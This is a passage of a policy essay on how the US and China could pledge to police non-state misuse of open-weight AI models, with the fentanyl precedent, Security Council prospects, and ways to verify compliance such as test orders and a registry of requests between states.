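Researchers in both countries had suggested more than their governments agreed to. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and several of its members wrote essays for Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. NTI and CACDA, an American and a Chinese arms control organisation, made recommendations in their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). Loke and Casper made recommendations in The Wire China, and MacCarthy and Schonander describe one by the industry analyst Paul Triolo.

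The proposals would have very different effects on someone who misuses an open-weight model at home.

| Who proposed it | What the governments would do | Likely effect on the misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Chan | Agree on safeguards for models, share information about misusers and open a hotline | Can remove the safeguards; the rest helps once somebody notices the attack |
| Qi Haotian | Begin with parallel safety practices for a few high-risk uses, and help poorer countries | Small at first, larger if better police work follows |
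| Zheng Lefeng | Restrict access to the most dangerous abilities and inputs, and take the issue to the UN | May have trouble getting supplies, but not published weights |
| Triolo | Define red lines, including one for use by non-state actors | Depends on what happens to people who cross the line |
| NTI and CACDA | Require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers | May be caught buying DNA, but can still attack a hospital's network |
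| Loke and Casper | Set shared standards for high-risk open-weight models | None from models already published, though later ones may be safer |

Zheng comes closest to proposing a duty on states. The essay points out that nuclear controls made governments regulate the companies and individuals in their jurisdictions, and it asks the UN to clarify "states' responsibilities for preventing AI misuse and diffusion". But a country can punish misuse without stopping the spread of models, which China's developers depend on.

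Qi is warier of "broad limitations on capability diffusion" and would focus on clearly defined uses, such as breaking into health care networks or helping to design pathogens. A use pledge would have to list much the same acts. Qi also thinks the worst risks arise where capable tools are available, oversight is weak, and countries' police and courts cooperate poorly, which is a good argument for funding investigators as well as model safety.

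Chan worries about "safety arbitrage", in which criminals seek out the country whose AI systems have the fewest restrictions. They could also seek out the country with the weakest police. Chan's proposal to share information, including example prompts and who likely wrote them, would work best for closed models, whose developers have logs.

Loke and Casper argue that open-weight models suit two governments that distrust each other, because researchers anywhere can download a model and test whether it meets a standard. Such tests help to check developers, but they can't show whether the police in either country pursue people who misuse the model. They would therefore be much more useful for verifying a pledge about releasing models than a pledge about their use.

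The statement by the two arms control organisations is the most practical because each country could pass the law it proposes. The signatories want mandatory screening "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", so the resulting laws could easily be weak. Neither organisation can commit its government, but the Chinese signature suggests that Beijing has no strong objection.

### Whether to negotiate at all

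MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the official dialogue well short of these ideas. They want technical experts to exchange tests and safeguards, and each government to adopt whatever it finds useful without asking for anything in return. They reject a binding treaty or "even shared norms" as goals and think Triolo's red lines are too ambitious for the next phase. They would also avoid pressing China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back its companies. (Elsewhere MacCarthy favours an American ban on open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, so this isn't a general defence of publishing them.)

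Their approach suits model testing better than policing, because a country benefits from a good test even if no other country uses it. An American hospital gains little from China's law against hacking unless Chinese police act on American requests. Those police have little reason to spend months on cases with foreign victims unless American police do the same for Chinese victims, so the two countries have to negotiate that exchange.

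Some Americans want the talks to limit what China builds. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, hopes for agreements that would probably "place some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest constraints on American abilities. Chinese researchers are understandably suspicious. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing" open-source models and other civilian technology. To securitize something is to treat it as a security threat, which makes exceptional restrictions easier to defend.

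The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* also reports Cai's view that China would not accept a passive role in a framework designed by the United States alone. She published that view on 14 May, the day Bessent talked of rolling out American values to the world.

Her warning is a strong objection to an access pledge but a much weaker one to a use pledge, which would leave developers free to publish. She also lists cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud among the subjects on which the two countries should cooperate. Her objection would be strong again if the use pledge also banned altered models in terms vague enough to worry ordinary developers.

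### Fentanyl as a precedent

China has already promised the United States several times that it will police the private trade in fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid that chemical companies in China used to ship to American buyers. As with AI misuse, private parties were responsible and many of their victims were abroad. Some of fentanyl's ingredients, known as precursors, also have lawful uses.

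In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs, and the controls took effect in May 2019. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States then fell sharply. But Chinese companies sold precursors to Mexican gangs, which made the drug themselves. When regulators listed one chemical, sellers switched to others not yet listed.

China suspended the cooperation in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It resumed after Xi met Biden in November 2023.

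In 2025 Trump put a tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl. That May the two governments agreed to "take aggressive actions" against the flow of fentanyl and its precursors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*. After a meeting in South Korea in the autumn, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed a Chinese commitment to "halt the flow" of precursors into the United States. Read literally, this is an obligation of result, which no government could be sure of meeting.

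In return, the United States cut the tariff from 20 percent to 10 percent, effective 10 November (Walczyk 2025, *U.S. & China Trade Talks*). On the same day, China announced that exporters would need a licence to send 13 precursor chemicals to the United States, Canada or Mexico. The licence rule was much easier to verify than the promise to halt the flow, because anyone could read it.

There is less evidence of results. In September 2026 Xinhua reported that the two countries had jointly solved several cases involving precursors and new drugs and arrested dozens of suspects. The announcement included no names, quantities or convictions. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, but that was before the 2025 promises, and researchers have several competing explanations for the decline.

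The precedent shows that China will regulate its own companies for the benefit of people abroad if it gets something in return. China may not need constant pressure to keep doing so. The two governments were still reporting joint cases in September 2026, seven months after the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the fentanyl tariff does not authorise tariffs.

AI misuse would be harder to police than the chemical trade in one respect, because someone with a downloaded model may never send anything suspicious across a border. Customs officers can seize a drum of chemicals, and a laboratory can identify its contents. Sellers of altered models are more like chemical suppliers, since they have to advertise and deliver a product.

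The two countries' interests are closer on AI than on fentanyl. Most of the people killed by fentanyl from this trade are in North America, but hackers and engineered pathogens threaten China as well, so Beijing has its own reasons to want an arrangement that works.

An AI pledge that named particular models would have the same problem as the changing list of chemicals, because misusers would switch to other models within months. China's 2019 controls avoided part of this problem by covering fentanyl-type drugs as a class. An AI pledge could likewise define the forbidden conduct without naming models.

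### Prospects in the Security Council

A Chapter VII resolution would bind every state, and one government could not suspend it over a dispute about Taiwan. The Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023, at Britain's initiative. Secretary-General António Guterres warned that terrorists and criminals could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale. Russia's representative doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. The Council debated AI again in December 2024 and September 2025, but none of the three debates led to a resolution. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members.

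The United States looks like the first obstacle. At the 2025 debate, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said his government would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

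This need not rule out a use pledge. The United States proposed Resolution 1540, which left each country to write its own laws and created no international regulator. A resolution modelled on it would require little new US legislation. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system. His administration can evidently accept some international role on weapons, but it would probably still distrust any resolution that regulated "AI" in general.

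China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, a spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. This call is closer to a use pledge than anything in the 2026 summit texts. Within the UN, China may prefer the General Assembly, where developing countries have most of the votes. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Zheng would start with these bodies, although they can't bind anyone.

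Russia could veto a resolution or demand major concessions for its support. It already wants the cybercrime treaty's protocol to cover extremism as well as the criminal use of AI, and might seek similar wording from the Council. Other members would be better off with no resolution than with one that gave governments a UN mandate to prosecute their critics for what they generate with a chatbot.

Many other countries would repeat their complaint from 2004 that a few powerful states were making law for everyone. They could add that the countries with the leading AI companies were telling everyone else to police the consequences. Qi and Cai both insist that poorer countries need a voice in any arrangement, and Qi also wants them to receive technical assistance. Without that assistance, a new resolution would mostly mean more laws to write for ministries that are still struggling with Resolution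 1540.

The most plausible resolution would therefore cover only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States already have to outlaw private attempts to make them. The Council could also require states to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers, and could make clear that the ban on helping such attempts covers anyone who knowingly adapts a model for a weapons plot. Governments could agree to this without settling their differences over open models. The 2027 review of Resolution 1540 would be a natural occasion, although the committee's recent difficulties suggest it might manage only a recommendation.

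A binding resolution on hacking is much less likely. The permanent members accuse each other of cyberattacks, and the United States and Britain doubt that due diligence is binding in cyberspace. More modestly, the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee could adopt non-binding principles on AI. Its 2022 Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new technologies was followed by such principles on drones and terrorist financing. Principles on AI could help police decide which records to preserve and what to request from other countries. But they would cover only terrorism, so they would probably not apply to a gang that attacked a hospital for money.

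## How a pledge could be checked

Each country bound by a use pledge will want to know if the others are keeping it, whether two governments signed it or the Security Council imposed it on every state. Outsiders can check whether the laws exist, whether the authorities enforce them, and whether misuse falls. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another.

| What to check | Evidence | How a government could fake it | How outsiders could misread it |
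|---|---|---|---|
| Laws exist | Statutes, penalties, a table of required measures like the 1540 matrix | Pass a law and never enforce it | They count a draft, or a law about something else |
| Authorities act | Budgets, court cases, answers to foreign requests, visits by foreign officials | Prosecute minor offenders and rehearse the visit | They take a small number of cases as neglect, though there may be little crime |
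| Misuse falls | Serious incidents that investigators trace to the territory | Let companies delete the logs that foreign investigators need | They mistake better tracing for more crime |

Laws are the easiest to check, because anyone can read a published statute, but they are also easy to overcount. CADE reports that by December 2025 about 97 percent of UN members had reformed their laws on cybercrime and electronic evidence or were doing so, but this figure may include countries that have only a draft. Only 134 states, or 69 percent, had offences that largely matched those in the Budapest Convention.

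Police work is harder to judge. A new cybercrime budget may pay for watching the government's critics, and foreign visitors mostly meet the officials their hosts choose. Even a conviction can mean little, as a case in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* shows. In December 2009, Thai forces found 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran on a cargo plane in Bangkok. A New Zealand company had hired the plane. Its only director, Lu Zhang, was a Burger King cook whom a company-formation firm paid fifteen dollars for each document she signed. A New Zealand court convicted Zhang on 74 counts of giving a false address, then let her go once it was clear that she knew nothing of any other crime. Her case would add 74 to a count of convictions, but when the book came out, nobody had identified the people behind the shipment, and what the formation firm did was legal.

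### The shell company experiment

The same three political scientists ran an experiment that is probably the best evidence of how far practice can fall short of a promised rule. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) requires countries to make sure the authorities can find out who really controls a company. The rule matters most for shell companies, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. By 2007 FATF's blacklist no longer included any country for failing to commit to its standards, so on paper the problem was mostly solved.

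Findley and colleagues tested this by posing as customers. Many countries don't license the firms that set up companies, so there is no complete list of these firms, and the researchers searched the web for them. They found 3,773: 1,785 in the United States, 444 in other members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. Using 21 invented identities, they sent 7,466 emails to firms in 182 countries. In each email, a supposed consultant asked what it would cost to set up a company and which identity documents the firm needed. The consultant claimed to want to pay less tax, limit liability and keep things confidential.

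The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email to firms, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the emails rather than to the firms. The baseline, low-risk customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Some other customers worked in government procurement and came from a country with a reputation for corruption. Others worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and came from a country associated with terrorism. Some emails from low-risk customers mentioned the international rule or the penalties for breaking it, or offered extra money for secrecy.

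Two people separately classified every reply. A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document, usually a passport. It complied partly if it asked for weaker proof, and not at all if it offered a company without asking for any proof of identity.

Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identification at all. The table covers the international sample, which included only 63 American firms. Its percentages are shares of all emails sent, including those that got no reply.

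| Email | Number sent | Offered a company without identification | Asked for certified identification | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer (baseline) | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Mentioned the international rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Mentioned penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offered extra money | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
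| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

Telling firms about the rule made no significant difference, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. Firms were less likely to ask for certified documents when they saw signs of corruption, which should have made them more careful. Signs of terrorism reduced offers of anonymous companies, though largely because more firms did not reply. In the separate American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut such offers from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of emails. Firms seem to have worried more about a domestic agency that could punish them than about an international standard.

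The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and only 8 in rich ones before one offered an untraceable company. In the American sample, just 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified identification. The governments that had done most to spread the rule were enforcing it worst. Since poorer countries did better, the researchers blame unwillingness in rich countries, not a lack of means. In places such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands, however, no firm offered an untraceable company, so a state can evidently make such firms obey if it licenses them and checks on them.

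About half the international emails and three-quarters of the American ones got no reply. If silence meant that firms were turning suspicious customers away, the rule was working better than the replies suggest. To test this, the researchers sent a harmless message to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. The study is still limited because the researchers never bought a company, and some firms that promised to ask for nothing might have wanted a passport before completing the sale.

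*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), by members of the same team, reports a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021. Offers without identification rose slightly, from 8.7 to 10 percent, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the decline may not be real, but ten more years of rule-making had produced no visible improvement.

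They also compared the first-round results with a score for each jurisdiction's laws on financial secrecy and money laundering. Places with stricter laws tended to have more compliant firms, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation, and the United States did far worse than its laws would suggest. For a use pledge, a table of statutes would therefore be only a weak guide to what happens in practice.

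Banks did no better, although the law regulates them much more closely. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed shell companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. The banks made little or no distinction between high-risk and low-risk customers. The researchers suggest that banks may simply follow routines, which would explain why offers of more business didn't sway them either.

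### Test orders for cloud companies and DNA suppliers

A pledge could use the same method on two control points for AI misuse, DNA suppliers and cloud companies. Testers would pose as a customer with no good reason to want a DNA sequence that the supplier ought to question, order it, and cancel before the supplier made anything. At a cloud company, they could test whether a customer with false papers could rent a large cluster, and whether the company acted on a report that someone was using its machines for an attack. They couldn't easily test whether the company noticed misuse without a report, because they would have to misuse the machines themselves.

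The shell company researchers worked without the firms' knowledge. They justified the deception on the grounds that each reply took only three to five minutes and that they destroyed the records identifying each firm. They also avoided signing anything, since signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime. Official testers would have to go further than the researchers did, so they would need consent. A state could consent in the pledge and require suppliers to accept tests as a condition of their licence. Suppliers would know that tests happen but not which orders are tests.

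Consent creates its own risk, because a real criminal or a foreign spy could claim to be a tester. Testers could guard against this by depositing a sealed description of each order with a neutral body before placing it. The police would then treat any order without a matching description as genuine. The host government should not see the descriptions in advance, or it could warn its companies.

A reliable check also needs enough tests. If one order in ten would get through, 25 tests would miss the problem about 7 percent of the time (0.9<sup>25</sup>), and 50 tests would miss it about half a percent of the time. If a country has only two or three suppliers, they would soon recognize the testers from 50 unusual orders, so the testers might have to spread the orders over several years.

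Test orders would be good evidence of whether a state makes its companies follow the rules, but no evidence of how its police treat someone who needs no supplier, such as the hospital attacker with a downloaded model and a computer at home.

### What a count of attacks can prove

Someone checking a pledge might want to count results. An invented example can illustrate how much such a count could prove. Ten serious attacks a year would start from a country if its police did nothing. Good policing stops half of them, and investigators trace one in five of the rest back to the country.

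A negligent state would have an average of two traced attacks a year (10 × 1/5), and a diligent one would have one (5 × 1/5). The actual number varies by chance. If the attacks are independent of each other, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* attacks when the average is *m*:

P(*k*) = e<sup>−*m*</sup> × *m*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *k*. Suppose investigators trace two attacks to the country in one year.

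- If the state is negligent, the probability of this is e<sup>−2</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> / 2 = 0.271.
- If the state is diligent, it is e<sup>−1</sup> × 1<sup>2</sup> / 2 = 0.184.

Two traced attacks in a year are only about 1.5 times as likely if a state is negligent as if it is diligent. Someone who initially thought negligence and diligence equally likely should now put the probability of negligence at about 60 percent, which is hardly enough for an accusation. If other countries accused every state with two or more traced attacks in a year, they would wrongly accuse a diligent state about one year in four. They would also miss a negligent state about 40 percent of the time.

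A longer observation period gives stronger evidence. Over five years, the averages are ten attacks for a negligent state and five for a diligent one. If investigators trace ten attacks, the probabilities are 0.125 for a negligent state (e<sup>−10</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> / 10!) and 0.018 for a diligent one (e<sup>−5</sup> × 5<sup>10</sup> / 10!). The ratio is about 7 to 1, and the same person should be about 87 percent sure of negligence. By then, though, the government may have changed, and today's open-weight models will be long out of date.

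All this assumes that investigators trace the same share of attacks everywhere, which is unlikely. A diligent state requires companies to keep logs and responds to foreign police, while a negligent state does neither, so investigators trace a larger share of the attacks launched from the diligent state.

| Share traced, negligent state | Share traced, diligent state | Averages over five years | What ten traced attacks suggest |
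|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 10 and 5 | Negligence, by 7 to 1 |
| 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 | 10 and 10 | Nothing |
| 1 in 10 | 2 in 5 | 5 and 10 | Diligence, by 7 to 1 |

Anyone who doesn't know that tracing differed would draw the wrong conclusion from the count in the last row. A government could therefore improve its record by making attacks harder to trace.

The calculation also assumes that attacks are traced independently of one another, which may be false. If a single gang carries out attacks in batches of five, and investigators trace either the whole batch or none of it, ten traced attacks amount to only two independent events, and the evidence after five years falls back to 1.5 to 1. The starting figure of ten attacks a year may also be wrong, since nobody knows the true figure for a real country. A large, diligent state that cuts its attacks from twenty a year to ten has the same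 number as a smaller, negligent state that prevents none of its ten.

The method fails for the rarest and worst harms. Suppose a negligent state would average one traced pathogen attack every fifty years and a diligent state one every hundred. The chance of five years without one is 90 percent for the negligent state and 95 percent for the diligent one. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence of diligence, and the only useful checks on that danger are inspections of the state's laws, DNA suppliers and police work.

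### A log of requests and answers

A government's response to another state's request for help is easier to observe than the number of attacks the government prevents. Both states have a copy of the request and know the date of the reply. But they may count requests differently, as Ukraine and Russia did when they disagreed by hundreds about how many had passed between them. A neutral registry could prevent such disputes by numbering each request.

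Under such a system, the country whose hospital is under attack, C, would deal with the attacker's country, A, as follows:

1. C sends A a notice with the times, network addresses and damage, and says what it wants A to do. The registry records the date and the type of incident, but not the evidence.
2. A's contact point acknowledges the notice within a day and has the relevant companies preserve their records within three.
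3. Within 30 days, A gives a reasoned answer. It may report what it found, explain which steps it took without success, ask for technical help, or refuse on a ground that the pledge allows.
4. C records whether it considers the answer adequate, and A may reply.
5. After a year, A adds the outcome, such as an arrest, a conviction or a closed case. Reviewers from other states read a random sample of the files.

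The deadlines are guesses, but they would have to be much shorter than is normal now. A Council of Europe assessment from 2013 and 2014 found that answers to legal assistance requests took 6 to 24 months, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*. Those requests often sought evidence for a trial, but the first answer under the pledge would be less formal and would mainly show that somebody had looked into the matter.

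Parts of the system already exist. UNIDIR (2023) describes "ping" tests, in which an organisation sends a trial message to each country's contact point and measures how long the reply takes. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* reports that most states had named contacts for the UN's cyber directory and taken part in its first ping test. Testing matters because a contact point is useless in a crisis if nobody answers. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

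Adding the log to an existing channel would be better than creating another one. In a United Nations transcript of the 2026 cyber talks, Vanuatu's delegate worries about coherence as channels multiply, and lists the directory, the cybercrime convention's round-the-clock network and the links between national computer emergency teams. In a small country, the same few people may have to answer all of them.

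### How governments could mislead the log

Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so C will sometimes send its notice to the wrong country. The system still works as long as A's record in the log depends on its answers and not on the number of notices it receives. If A finds that someone in another country controlled the hijacked computer, it has done its duty once it reports this and passes on the evidence. A hostile government might also send A hundreds of baseless notices to make it miss deadlines. The requirement to include times, addresses and damage would stop the crudest of these, and reviewers could strike out others, but a careful forgery might still waste weeks of police time.

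C may not want to reveal that it found the attacker by spying, and A may not want to reveal an investigation before it makes an arrest. The registry partly avoids this problem because it holds no evidence, and A could mark a case as "under investigation" for six months before it had to explain the delay to the reviewers in confidence. But if C withholds its evidence, it can't expect a thorough investigation.

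A government that tolerates hackers is the hardest case, because it can answer every notice politely and on time by saying that it found nothing. One such answer is weak evidence that the government isn't investigating, but a series of them may be strong evidence. Suppose competent police who try would identify a suspect in three out of ten cases with evidence of this quality. The chance that they would fail ten times in a row is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 percent, while a government that never tries would fail every time. Ten failures in a row therefore favour "never tried" over "competent and trying" by about 35 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than ten traced attacks in five years.

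That figure also has weaknesses. Ten notices about one well-hidden gang should count as closer to one case than ten, and a police force with three cybercrime officers may fail however hard it tries. The reviewers should therefore offer help first. A weak state has good reason to accept, so a refusal would be suspicious. They could also compare A's results for different victims. If A's police usually find people who attack local banks but never those who attack foreign hospitals, lack of skill is a poor explanation for the failures.

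A could still refuse to arrest anyone, but other states would have a documented reason to impose their own penalties or to wait until the suspect travels. Polish police, for example, arrested a travelling REvil member at the border.

If arrests earned credit in the log, governments could use selective prosecution to get it. A government could arrest a critic and call it AI misuse, or convict someone like Lu Zhang and leave the organisers alone. The log should therefore give no credit for the number of arrests, and should count an arrest only if it responds to a numbered notice, concerns conduct that the pledge lists, and is of someone whom C accepts as a plausible suspect. C's view is a useful check because C wants the real attacker caught.

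C could also abuse the system by describing an exiled journalist as a hacker. A must be free to refuse such a request, and a reasoned refusal should be logged as a proper answer. Governments that shelter criminals will also claim that the requests they receive are abusive, so the reviewers would have to read refusals with particular care.

### Who controls the record

UNODC's *Mechanism for the Review of Implementation of the United Nations Convention* (2011) describes how countries are reviewed under the UN Convention against Corruption. Each country fills in a checklist about itself, and officials from two other countries review the answers. The organisers choose the two reviewing countries by lot, one of them from the same region as the country under review, and two countries may not review each other. These rules make it harder to trade favours, although a country may ask for a new draw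 twice.

The rest of the procedure is much gentler than FATF's mutual evaluations and gives the country under review a great deal of control. Reviewers can visit only if the country agrees. They may not rank countries, and the process must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The country must also agree to the final report, which stays confidential unless the country publishes it, though the UN publishes a summary.

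These concessions probably explain why so many states take part, but they also slow the reviews. Each review should ideally take no more than six months, and each cycle was meant to last five years. States set up the system in 2009, and by June 2026 reviewers had finished summaries for 181 of 190 countries in the first cycle and 131 in the second, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Yearly NGO briefing on the margins of the 17th IRG* (2026). Countries delayed the second cycle mainly by returning the checklist late and by being slow to approve their reports. The UN's staff have now suggested a more realistic timetable of 13 months.

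A new phase of reviews will begin in 2027 and look more at practice. It will cover how countries dealt with earlier criticisms, including "examples of results achieved that States Parties under review decide to share". Countries that choose their own examples will naturally choose good ones. The UNCAC Coalition, which campaigns for stronger reviews, calls this wording vague in its *Analysis of CoSP11 resolution on the next phase of the IRM* and wants countries to provide statistics and information on investigations and enforcement. Countries still don't have to report on their progress after a review or publish the full report, though most that have completed their reviews have published it.

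The Council of Europe came closer to checking how states answer each other's requests. After assessing legal assistance, its cybercrime committee invited members to report within 18 months on how they had followed up on its recommendations. *Follow up to the Assessment Report on Mutual Legal Assistance* (2016) compiles the replies. They are useful for learning which reforms countries have tried, but each country describes its own progress, and a state that waited two years for an answer can't add its own account.

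A log for a use pledge could use the drawing of lots and the ban on mutual reviews, but it should not require a country to approve what the record contains. The registry can enter the date of a notice as soon as it arrives and, if the deadline passes without a reply, enter "no answer" without asking anyone's permission.
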